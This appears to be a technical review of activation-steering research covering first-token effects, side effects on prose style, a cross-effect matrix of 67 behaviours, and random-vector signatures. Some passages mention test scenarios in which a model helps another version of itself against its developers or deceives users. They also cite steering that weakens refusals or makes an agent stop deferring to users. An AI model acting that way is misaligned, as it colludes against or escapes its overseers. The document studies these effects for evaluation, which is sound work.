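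The test leaves a quarter of the gain unexplained. That quarter may come from other opening words or from changes later in the reply, where the bonus is smaller than at the first token but can still decide between two nearly tied tokens.

The results for Llama suggest that the later changes can be harmful. With greedy decoding, the last-layer vector raised average accuracy only from 21.5% to 21.6%. Adding "Step" to the prompt did better. Sinii and colleagues think this may be because the vector is still applied after the first word and so disturbs the later steps too.

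*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that the per-token KL divergence caused by steering was largest in the first few tokens of the reply.

### Vectors at earlier layers do more

The fixed-bonus explanation does not apply to the rest of the network. Moving the vector down one layer produced a larger gain in accuracy, and a case study of Qwen found effects on more kinds of words. The vector still raised the probability of "To" at the start. It also favoured words that describe a process, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution". In other places it favoured a new line, or the symbol that begins a Python comment, over continuing the sentence. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words may keep the model from ending its solution too early.

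To find where these extra effects came from, the researchers added the same vector after the final layer's computations instead of before them. In Qwen, its benefit shrank to roughly that of the last-layer vector. When the vector bypassed only the attention block, more than half of the benefit remained, so the feed-forward block seems to produce much of it. A single layer of processing was enough to give the same vector different effects in different contexts.

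They also compared how vectors at different layers changed Qwen's residual stream at the final layer. On average, the vectors from all earlier layers pushed it in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 between them, but the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. The effect of an earlier vector also varied with the text. For a vector in the middle of the network, the push at a given token had an average similarity of about 0.7 to that vector's mean push, whereas a last-layer vector pushes in exactly the same direction at every token.

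Most steering experiments use the middle layers, which also gave the highest accuracies in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. But they traced the effect on individual words only for the last two layers, and they note that the effects of middle-layer vectors are harder to identify. Their result on the opening word is therefore best supported for steering in the last two layers, which researchers seldom use.

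### Direct effects and what follows from them

The test with "To", like KL divergence, separates steering's direct effect on the probabilities at a position from its indirect effects, which come from changes in the earlier text. The model wrote everything after "To" without any vector, so every later difference was an indirect effect, caused by that one word.

That indirect effect was large. With a net gain of 10 points averaged over the six sets, at least one problem in ten went from a wrong answer to a right one. In a 300-token solution, the intervention acted on one position, or 0.3% of the text. Switching a single token changes the context for every later token, so the calculations, the length and the conclusion could all change.

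Turner and colleagues scored existing text, which captures only the direct effects of steering on each word. Comparing finished replies also captures indirect effects, where a changed word alters the words after it. To separate the two, a researcher can start from the steered first token and let the model continue without the vector, or start from the unsteered first token and steer everything after it. If the second version hardly differs from an unsteered reply, most of the change in the fully steered reply came from its first token.

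The distinction matters for claims about style as well as accuracy. Suppose a model's normal reply to a maths question is just "The answer is 12". A vector that changes only the first word to "To" might lead the model to write ten numbered steps with a formal explanation, and a judge who scored both replies would record differences in length, layout and tone. Later experiments that found wide shifts in style also scored finished replies, so their vectors may have acted directly on only a few positions.

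## Steering eleven behaviours and scoring fifteen properties of the prose

Some of the strongest evidence for broad effects comes from Adarsh and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen. They steered three chat models towards and away from eleven behaviours and compared the finished replies, so the differences they measured combine direct and indirect effects. They ran 495 statistical tests for changes in properties of the prose, and 424 were significant. But the evidence is better for some properties than for others, and they did not check whether a random vector of the same size would have similar effects.

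### Models, questions and vectors

The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have 8 to 9 billion parameters each. Each behaviour has its own set of questions, and each question has two opposing answers. The eleven sets contain 8,284 questions. The set on short-sightedness, for example, includes a choice between a million dollars today and a billion a year from now. Other sets deal with wealth, the use of physical force, conscientiousness, and whether the model would help another version of itself against its developers.

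The researchers made CAA vectors for each behaviour and model, and chose the layer where the vector most strongly shifted the choice between the two answers. These layers ranged from 12 to 18 in Llama, 14 to 23 in Qwen and 23 to 30 in Gemma. None is the last layer of its model, so the vectors do more than add a fixed bonus.

Each model answered with greedy decoding at eight strengths, from −4 to +4 times the smallest push used for that model.

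### From 1,028 proposed differences to fifteen properties

The researchers had a language model compare replies and describe the differences in its own words, which produced 1,028 candidate properties. They merged the synonyms by hand and dropped the infrequent ones, leaving 26. An LLM judge then read each question with both replies, picked out evidence for each property, and scored each reply 0 for little or no presence of the property, 1 for moderate or 2 for strong.

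The headline result is that 424 tests, or 86% of the total, were significant, but the properties were chosen because a model had already detected differences in them. The figure therefore does not estimate what share of all possible text properties steering would change.

To check the judge, a human annotator scored a sample of the same replies. For 23 of the 26 properties, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

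κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two scorers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The researchers used a weighted version of κ, which gives partial credit when the two scores are close. They kept a property if κ was at least 0.41 for the scorers' agreement about which of the two replies had more of it. Twelve properties passed, with an average κ of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

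Hedging (κ = 0.34), persuasion and the use of examples were among the eleven that failed. Steering may well affect them too, but this judge's scores were too unreliable to show whether it does.

Agreement was often lower on the scores than on which of two replies had more of a property. For formality, κ was 0.29 on the 0–2 scores and 0.43 on which reply was more formal. For repetition, the values were 0.23 and 0.44. The judge is therefore better at ranking two replies than at scoring each one.

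### Why ambiguity and contradiction are hard to validate

The other three properties (ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor) are rare. Fewer than 15% of pairs had a score above zero, and κ can be misleadingly low when almost every case falls in one category. Adarsh and colleagues therefore used two other measures, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK. Average PABAK was 0.90, and they kept all three properties.

These measures can be high even when the judge and the human mark different cases. Suppose each marks 6 replies out of 100 as ambiguous, but they have none of the 6 in common. They still agree on the 88 replies that neither marked. With two categories, PABAK is 2 × 0.88 − 1, or 0.76, and AC1 is 0.86, while κ is slightly below zero.

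*Measuring agreement between decision support reminders*, on computer-generated prompts for doctors, contains a real case of this kind. For one rarely needed reminder about anti-platelet drugs, PABAK was 0.85 and κ was 0.10. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends reporting both measures for this reason. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a more direct check, positive agreement:

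positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of cases that both scorers marked, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them marked. In the example above it is zero. A figure for positive agreement on ambiguity would show how often the judge and the human recognised the same ambiguous replies.

If the judge agrees only moderately with a single annotator, it is also unclear whether the judge is poor or people disagree about the property. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three human annotators, so that one person's habits don't decide the result.

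### What changed

For each model, behaviour and property, the researchers compared the scores of paired replies with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. They then corrected for the number of tests. With three models and eleven behaviours, each property had 33 tests.

| Property | A high score means that the reply | Effect of steering |
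|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | can be read in more than one way | up in 94% of tests |
| Contradiction | contains claims that cannot all be true | up in 91% |
| Metaphor | uses words figuratively | up in 76% |
| Repetition | repeats itself without adding anything | up in 61% |
| Formality | reads like professional writing | down in 46%, up in 30% |
| Evidence | backs its claims with facts or sources | down in 49%, up in 33% |
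| Reasoning depth | explains why in several steps | up in Qwen, down in Llama and Gemma |
| Contextualisation | guides the reader's interpretation | up in Qwen, down in Llama and Gemma |

Steered replies also referred to the model itself more often and left more room for other viewpoints. Technical vocabulary, evaluative language, personal address and emotional tone rose in some combinations of model and behaviour and fell in others. The fifteenth property was whether a reply offered an alternative to the proposed course of action.

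The results for ambiguity and contradiction consistently favour the steered replies, in 31 and 30 of 33 tests respectively. This suggests that the judge was not scoring at random, though its scores may reflect something that often accompanies ambiguity, such as clumsy sentences.

The results for formality and evidence support a weaker claim. Steering changed formality in about three quarters of the tests, raising it in nearly two fifths of those cases and lowering it in the rest. A company that used a steering vector for a new behaviour could therefore expect formality to change, but would have little basis for predicting the direction. Adarsh and colleagues also list reduced use of technical terms among their main conclusions, although their detailed results for that property are mixed.

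### Consistent changes can still be small

The number of significant tests does not show how large the changes were. The question sets average about 750 questions each. If formality rose by one point in 28 of 750 pairs and fell by one point in 12, the result would be significant even though 95% of the replies kept the same score.

Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add an effect size, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation:

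r = (R₊ − R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

R₊ is the sum of the ranks for pairs in which the property increased, and R₋ is the sum for pairs in which it decreased. The averages were about 0.80 for ambiguity, 0.75 for contradiction and 0.37 for metaphor, all increases. The researchers report these figures with a minus sign because they subtract the steered score from the unsteered one. They conclude that the shifts are substantial.

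However, r measures how consistently scores move in one direction, and it leaves out every pair with equal scores. If, in 1,000 pairs, 90 replies become more ambiguous by one point, 10 become less ambiguous by one point and 900 stay the same, r is 0.80, but the average score rises by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. For a rare property, a high r is good evidence that steering tends to push replies one way, but most replies might still not show the property at all.

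The researchers also checked how the scores relate to perplexity, the usual measure of damage from steering. None of the rank correlations exceeded 0.38. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.38 means that if two replies differ on both measures, the one with the higher perplexity also has the higher property score about 69% of the time. Perplexity alone would therefore miss many of these changes. (Errors by the judge also lower the correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat closer.)

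The fifteen properties overlap only partly. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.52, for reasoning depth and contextualisation in Qwen. Length explains some of the variation. For the six properties that the researchers later tried to correct, the rank correlation with word count reached about 0.6.

### An ambiguous reply, and whether the new answer caused it

In one published example, Llama is asked whether it would agree to deceive users with false promises, as an older version of the model wants. Option (A) is yes and option (B) is no. The unsteered reply is (B), with the explanation that deceiving users would compromise the model's integrity. The steered reply contains an offer to help, followed by "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case." It is impossible to tell whether this is agreement or refusal, and the judge raised the ambiguity score from 0 to 2.

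The steering may have been strong enough to disrupt the refusal but too weak to replace it with a clear agreement. The ambiguity would then come from an incomplete change in the targeted behaviour rather than a separate effect on style. If this were the usual cause, ambiguity should fall again at strengths high enough to produce a clear agreement. Adarsh and colleagues found that the changes in most properties generally grew with strength, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though very strong steering can also garble a text for other reasons.

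Some contradictions might arise because the model restarts its answer to correct it. In one steered reply, Qwen discusses its view of rules, continues, "Wait, I'm sorry for the initial response," and then denies having any views. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) counted such restarts while steering models towards topics unrelated to the question. It found none in 7,892 unsteered trials. With steering, restarts appeared in 7.4% of replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but in no more than 1.2% of replies from the four smaller models, which included an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Explicit restarts therefore probably explain only a small part of the rise in contradiction.

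Completely changing the answer can also change the style. In the earlier dessert diet example, rejecting the idea called for reasons. Reasoning depth and self-reference might fall here simply because agreeing takes less explanation than refusing.

A comparison limited to pairs with the same answer would leave out such effects. The published examples include such pairs. In one, Gemma is asked to give tourists inaccurate transport information and refuses both with and without steering, but only the steered reply suggests a better way to help tourists. A property can therefore change while the answer stays the same, but the researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

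### Correcting the side effect with a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo some of the changes by adding a second vector for the property that had shifted. Suppose steering has removed the formality from a reply. The researchers had already computed a formality vector u from unsteered replies with formality scores of 2 and 0. They add it alongside the behaviour vector v:

h′ = h + αv + βu

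with β = k|α|. The factor k sets how strong the correction is relative to the original steering. If steering has introduced a property instead of removing it, the researchers subtract βu. In one version they add both vectors at the same layer, and in another they add u at the layer that works best for the property in question.

A third version first removes any overlap with the behaviour vector, so that the correction does not also push the behaviour up or down:

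u⊥ = u − [(u · v) / (v · v)] v

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The correction removes the part of u that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (0.1, 1), the corrected vector u⊥ is (0, 1).

The third version made little difference. At the middle layers, where the corrections take place, the behaviour and property vectors had an average cosine similarity close to zero, so there was little overlap to remove. The similarity grew in magnitude, whether positive or negative, towards the later layers. The researchers suggest that this may partly explain why steering a behaviour also changes the style, but they did not test this by intervening on the later layers.

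They tried the correction on six properties, and only on replies in which steering had moved the score from one end of the scale to the other. They raised k step by step until the score returned to its unsteered value. In the table, "restored" is the share of replies for which this worked. "Preference kept" is the share of those restored replies in which the model still favoured the same answer as under steering. Its range covers the three models and both directions of correction.

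| Property | Restored | Preference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% | 89–99% |
| Terminology | 86% | 90–99% |
| Formality | 83% | 61–96% |
| Reasoning depth | 80% | 84–98% |
| Contextualisation | 79% | 86–97% |
| Repetition | 48% | 96–100% |

Overall, the correction restored 78% of replies, and about 93% of those kept the preference, so about 72% of attempts achieved both. Ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor, which increased most consistently, were not among the six properties, so there is no evidence that this method can correct them.

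Repetition was the main failure. Strong repetition was rare before steering, and fewer than 200 unsteered replies had a repetition score of 2. That was too few to build a vector from, so the researchers used steered replies instead. They think the resulting vector may have been mixed up with the behaviour vectors.

### How much credit the second vector deserves

The 78% figure depends on a generous definition of success. The researchers could try up to eight correction strengths on each reply from Qwen, and the reply counted as a success if any of them worked. If each of eight attempts had an independent 10% chance of reaching the target by luck, 57% of replies would reach it at least once. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar texts, so the share reached by luck would probably be lower. The overall figure also uses whichever of the three versions worked best for each combination of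 model, property and direction, although the three usually performed about equally well.

Adarsh and colleagues did not compare u with a random vector of the same size, tried at the same strengths on the same replies. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many scores returned because of u's direction and how many because any further disturbance was likely to change an extreme score.

For reasoning depth, the correction succeeded in 96% of cases when it had to remove reasoning that steering had added, but in only 63% when it had to restore reasoning that steering had removed. Almost any damage to a reply could remove its reasoning, but a random change seems unlikely to add a good explanation. The 63% is therefore arguably better evidence than the 96% that the vector represents the intended meaning.

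The researchers counted a preference as kept if the same one of the two answer options still had the higher logit, so a preference could weaken considerably and still count as kept. On average, corrected steering had 86% to 89% of its original effect on the logits, so the correction somewhat reduced the intended change.

A correction can leave the model's preference unchanged and still change its advice. In one example, the model is asked whether it would accept a ten-dollar bill to stop two people arguing over it. The unsteered Qwen reply declines and recommends returning the money or reporting it to the authorities. The steered reply accepts without explanation. The corrected reply also accepts and gives a reason, but adds that it would be more appropriate to involve the authorities or a mediator. It passes both of the researchers' tests, even though its reasoning is close to the original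 advice.

Other researchers have found larger gaps between preferences on multiple-choice questions and behaviour in free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published CAA vectors and found that the refusal vector strongly affected the choice between A and B but did not increase refusal in open-ended replies, while the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in open-ended replies. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering for hallucination and steering against it both raised the average hallucination score in free text, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Tan and colleagues, whose measure of steerability the Copenhagen researchers adopted, cite earlier work in which the two kinds of test generally agreed. The 93% figure is therefore reasonable evidence about the choice between two answers and weaker evidence about the rest of the reply.

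The researchers also read 484 successfully corrected replies, chosen at random. They found 74% to be clean, 16% repetitive and 4% nonsensical, and a few had other problems such as bad grammar. Some of these defects probably came from the original steering, since steering alone often increased repetition. The researchers give no matching figures for steered replies without a correction, so the check doesn't show whether the second vector made the replies better or worse overall.

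### No random vector and no unrelated prompts

The main experiment has no control vector either. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered replies only with unsteered ones. The results therefore show how these vectors change replies at these strengths, but not how much of the change depends on the vectors' directions.

This doubt is greatest for ambiguity and contradiction, which increased for almost every behaviour in all three models, as one would expect if steering disrupted the model in some general way. Reasoning depth rose in Qwen and fell in the other two models, which looks less like a general disturbance, although different models might react differently to the same kind of disturbance.

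Some evidence from other studies suggests that random vectors do little. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered one of the same Gemma models to explain things by analogy. The steering vector raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, while random vectors of the same size left it at about 3.22. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved judged scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times their calibrated strength. But Ong's check was small and used a single random seed, Xu did not score ambiguity or contradiction, and the Copenhagen experiment used different strengths. These results therefore make it less likely that random vectors alone could account for the Copenhagen results, but don't rule it out.

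The researchers tested each steering vector on the kind of question they had used to build it, usually one about the model's own values, abilities or preferences. A question such as whether the model would seek wealth leaves plenty of room for contradictions and remarks about the model's nature. The experiment therefore shows that several properties can change within one kind of conversation, but not how far the effect extends to other kinds.

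## Steering one behaviour and measuring sixty-seven

Ong and colleagues, at Singapore Management University, tested steering on a wider range of conversations than the Copenhagen researchers did. They steered three chat models towards and away from about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and scored every reply on 67. On average, a vector changed the scores of 22 to 33 behaviours besides the one it targeted. Much of this change followed a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse.

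### Building the cross-effect matrix

The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include using analogies, disclosing uncertainty and refusing borderline requests. The researchers fixed the list in advance, whereas the fifteen prose properties in the Copenhagen study came from differences that a model had already identified.

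For each behaviour they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer. They kept a vector only if it reliably moved its own behaviour's score in the intended direction. They still measured the behaviours that had no working vector.

The researchers used 16 prompts from each of the six sets mentioned earlier, which range from ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight" to questions about a supplied document.

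For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They counted text as coherent if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and it did not become too repetitive. They chose five evenly spaced strengths across this range, from the strongest steering against the behaviour to the strongest steering towards it, and sampled four replies to each prompt at each strength. This produced about 128,000 replies per model.

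A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, acted as the judge and rated every reply on every behaviour from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the four possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, if the judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 2 and 10% to a rating of 3, the score is 2.1.

They then fitted a straight line for each prompt, with the score s against the strength α:

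slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for disclosing uncertainty are 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5. The slope is 0.21 per unit of strength, so the fitted score rises by 0.84 across the full range of four units.

The average slope over all 96 prompts is one cell of a table that the researchers call the cross-effect matrix. The cell in row i and column j holds the effect of steering behaviour i on the score for behaviour j.

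To separate real effects from noise, they tested whether each average slope differed from zero, using the slope divided by its standard error. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. A pair counts as coupled if steering one behaviour significantly changes the other.

### How common and how large the side effects were

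| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs that were coupled | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative, which means making suggestions the user did not ask for, changed 36 other behaviours. Steering for detecting harmful intent changed nine. The largest side effect in that model came from steering for clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

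The median of 0.20 to 0.25 is small, though far above the 0.007 or so that random directions produced in the small check described earlier. It covers the whole range of strengths, so steering at full strength in one direction would typically change an unsteered reply's score by about half as much. A shift of 0.2 can leave the judge's most likely rating unchanged. For example, if the probability of a 3 rises from 10% to 30% and the rest stays on 2, the score goes from 2.1 to 2.3, but 2 is still the most likely rating.

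The main results were reproducible. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same sign in the other half.

Differences between the six prompt sets were much less reliable. In Gemma-3-4B, after the researchers subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining differences correlated at only 0.28 between halves. The matrix is therefore good evidence about average effects across varied prompts, but poor evidence about which kind of prompt will show a particular side effect.

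### More elaborate or more terse

The side effects tend to occur together. To a first approximation, two lists of numbers can reproduce much of the matrix:

effect of steering i on behaviour j ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

The number aᵢ measures how strongly a vector pushes along a shared pattern, and bⱼ measures how the score for a behaviour responds to that pattern. If a vector for thoroughness has an a of 2, and b is 0.3 for giving examples and −0.2 for punchiness, the vector should raise the score for examples by 0.6 and lower the score for punchiness by 0.4. A vector for brevity with an a of −1.5 should lower the score for examples by 0.45 and raise the score for punchiness by 0.3.

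One such pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix for all three models. Replies at one end show more initiative, give more examples and give background ideas to prepare the reader, while those at the other end are punchy and answer only what the user asked.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns of comparable size the matrix contains:

effective number = (Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴

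Here σₖ is the size of pattern k. Five equally large patterns give a value of 5, and a single pattern gives 1. After the researchers rescaled the behaviours so that the most sensitive ones did not dominate, the value was 4.6 to 4.9. Shuffled versions of the matrix gave 23 to 26.

A judge could create a pattern like this by itself through a halo effect, where a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that the qualities in a scoring guide can interfere with each other more as the list grows. To guard against this, the Singapore judge scored each behaviour in a separate prompt, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also does. Some halo effect may remain, but it need not be worse than a person's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with two trained raters on each of two sets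 of essays, and no model showed a stronger halo effect than the rater who showed more of it.

If the judge or the list of behaviours were responsible for the pattern, it should also dominate the scores of unsteered replies. In those scores, the largest pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. Comparing this with 64% exaggerates the difference, because the researchers hadn't rescaled the behaviours for that figure, and averaging over 96 prompts removes noise that remains in the scores of single replies. But the effective number of patterns, calculated on rescaled scores in both cases, still differed greatly, at 29 to 32 without steering and about five with it.

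### Whether the pattern is just length

Elaborate replies are usually longer, and a judge might give replies higher scores just for being long. To test this, the researchers multiplied each vector's effect on length by each behaviour's sensitivity to length. The products explained 11–19% of the variance in the matrix. When the researchers adjusted every score for the relationship between length and score in unsteered text, the main pattern's share of the variance rose from 56–65% to 71–76%.

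The pattern is still closely tied to length, since the vectors that pushed furthest towards elaboration also tended to lengthen replies the most (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.94). Most plausibly, these vectors make the model add material such as examples and next steps, which takes more words, and the judge responds more to that material than to the word count.

The pattern also leaves much unexplained. In 43% to 50% of the significant couplings, more than half of the effect remained after the researchers removed the pattern. But the remaining effects were often small, with a median of 0.08 to 0.14 points, close to the smallest effect the experiment could typically detect (about 0.10 to 0.12). For the four main safety behaviours, the pattern accounted for 41% to 43% of the total squared effect in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen.

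### Similar couplings in other experiments

A prompt can produce much the same trade-off as a vector. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to be concise, friendly, expert or to show one of nine other traits, and had a judge compare the replies with neutral ones. The effects clustered by length here too. The judge rated replies to the "concise" prompt as more expert than the neutral reply in only 26% of comparisons, and more helpful in 23%.

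Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in a Llama model by adding a steering vector for expertise. With the vector, the concise-prompted reply seemed more expert in 66% of comparisons, up from 28%, but it seemed more concise in 37%, down from 81%.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 tasks and counted, without using a judge, how often it asked the user for help and how often it used tools such as web search. Vectors for five traits all made it ask less, including the one meant to make it more deferential. Yet the vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with no cosine similarity above 0.086.

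Yap concludes that all five vectors act mainly on a single disposition to act independently. His measure of autonomy, however, also counts a model that does nothing at all as autonomous. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking mostly stopped the questions without a clear increase in other tool use, so the evidence is better for the other three. (Most of the vectors also acted at different layers, which makes their cosine similarities hard to interpret.)

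Some couplings may come from associations in the training data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone did not make the model discourage friendships. When the researchers later told it to explain science like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of replies to test questions about them, compared with 0% for a model that had not seen the documents. Activation steering could also make the model discourage friendships. This pairing was artificial, but ordinary text also links many traits. Detailed explanations, for instance, often include examples.

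### When A raises B but B lowers A

Side effects between two behaviours can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. This could be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while one focused on doubts may cover less of the subject. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

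Among pairs of behaviours that each had a significant effect on the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A stricter test, which required clear evidence for both effects, confirmed 174 of the 182 opposite-sign pairs that had enough data.

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting side effects, is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. If steering A raises B by 0.4 and steering B lowers A by 0.2, that prediction must have the wrong sign for at least one of them. Any other symmetric measure of similarity has the same problem.

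Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Asymmetry is only part of the reason these figures are low, because about 59% to 65% of the matrix's total squared size is symmetric, including each vector's effect on its own behaviour. A better similarity measure could in principle capture that symmetric part.

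The shortcut also fails as a safety check, because a vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. Low similarity is therefore no evidence that a vector leaves refusals unchanged.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They first trained a linear probe for each behaviour, a list of weights rⱼ that estimates the judge's score from the activations a few layers after the steered one. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. Both steps used only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. The forecast is

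predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The vector vᵢ steers the model towards behaviour i, and Wvᵢ estimates the effect of that steering on the activations a few layers later. The dot product (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ then estimates how far the steering should move the score for behaviour j. Swapping the behaviours gives (Wvⱼ) · rᵢ, which can have the opposite sign.

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the correct sign for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

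The new forecast's advantage over cosine similarity was much smaller on this test. Cosine similarity predicted the correct sign for 66% to 75% of the pairs it flagged, and a direct comparison did not show a reliable difference between the two methods. The new forecast ranked a vector's side effects better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

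The size of a side effect depended mainly on the measured behaviour, which alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had moved them therefore identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. Some aspects of a reply seem to shift easily under many different vectors.

### Earlier benchmarks of entangled behaviours

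Researchers had already measured side effects on a smaller scale. For *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, which are directions that an algorithm finds in the activations without labelled examples. A feature that is active in discussions of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10%, but also raised age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the results cover the model's choices and not its prose.

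The benchmark SteeringControl followed in 2025. In the current version, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compare five steering methods on three models and 18 datasets. They measure side effects as

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

taken over the datasets that the vector did not target. Squaring the differences stops them from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

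Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours such as flattery, and judgments on morality and politics, changed most. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Testing only reasoning would have made the effects of steering look much narrower than they were.

Siu and colleagues steered only refusal, hallucination and bias, so their benchmark can't show whether most effects work in both directions. The cross-effect matrix can show this because its rows and columns cover the same behaviours.

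A coupling may also reflect a real connection. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model along either of two dimensions of cultural values also moved it along the other. The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.47 in survey data from different countries.

### What behaviour scores say about wording

The judge in the Singapore study scored what a reply does, such as offering an example or flagging a risk, so its scores can't show how many words changed.

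On unsteered replies from Gemma-3-4B, twelve simple surface features of the text predicted the judge's scores with an average rank correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the probes that read the model's activations. Readers therefore cannot infer much about the surface of the text from a change in score.

A judge can also make the reverse mistake and take a change in vocabulary for a change in behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that researchers steered towards "evil". At first the steered text contained only loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", but the judge counted it as evil.

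Evidence that the scores match human judgment is also limited. Ong and colleagues checked 15 behaviours against ratings by one co-author, who made them by correcting a language model's drafts without seeing the judge's scores. Only four behaviours reached the required rank correlation of 0.70: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. Initiative and example generation, which are central to the main pattern, fell short. A second language model agreed closely with the first judge, at 0.93, but both models could be wrong about a behaviour in the same way.

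## What vectors with no intended meaning do to text

Every vector in the Copenhagen and Singapore experiments targeted a behaviour, so some of the changes in the text may have followed from that behaviour. Changes caused by a random vector need a different explanation, because it has no target behaviour. Ardoin and colleagues, at Freie Universität Berlin, steered four language models with random vectors and trained a classifier to identify from the finished text which vector the model had used. For the larger models, the classifier was almost always right. They wanted a hidden signature that would let a company recognise text from its own copy of a model, but their experiment also shows that a vector can change wording without targeting any behaviour.

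### Two copies of one model

The researchers took two copies of a model, gave each its own random vector, and had both respond to the same 1,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens. The vectors were sparse, with 99.7% of the numbers in each set to zero and the rest set to random values between −1 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, about 12 would be non-zero. The researchers added each copy's vector at its middle layer, at a strength of 5, every time it generated a token.

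Some prompts were questions from ELI5, an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. Others were the first six words of recent news articles, which the model had to continue.

The researchers then ran each text back through the original model, without a steering vector, and recorded the activations at the middle layer. They trained a small neural network to predict which copy had written a text from the activations at a single token. To classify a whole text, they took a majority vote of the predictions for its tokens. They tested the classifier only on prompts it had not seen in training.

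The model that reads the text back runs without the steering vector, so if both copies had written the same reply, its activations would have been identical and the classifier could only have performed at chance. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from differences in the tokens, which include punctuation and formatting as well as words. Random sampling also makes replies differ, but not in a consistent way that a classifier could learn, so chance is the right baseline and the experiment doesn't need a second unsteered run.

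The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of texts attributed to a copy that it wrote) and recall (the share of a copy's texts that the classifier attributed to it). Guessing between two copies scores about 50, and a perfect classifier scores 100. The scores are averages over five runs with different vectors.

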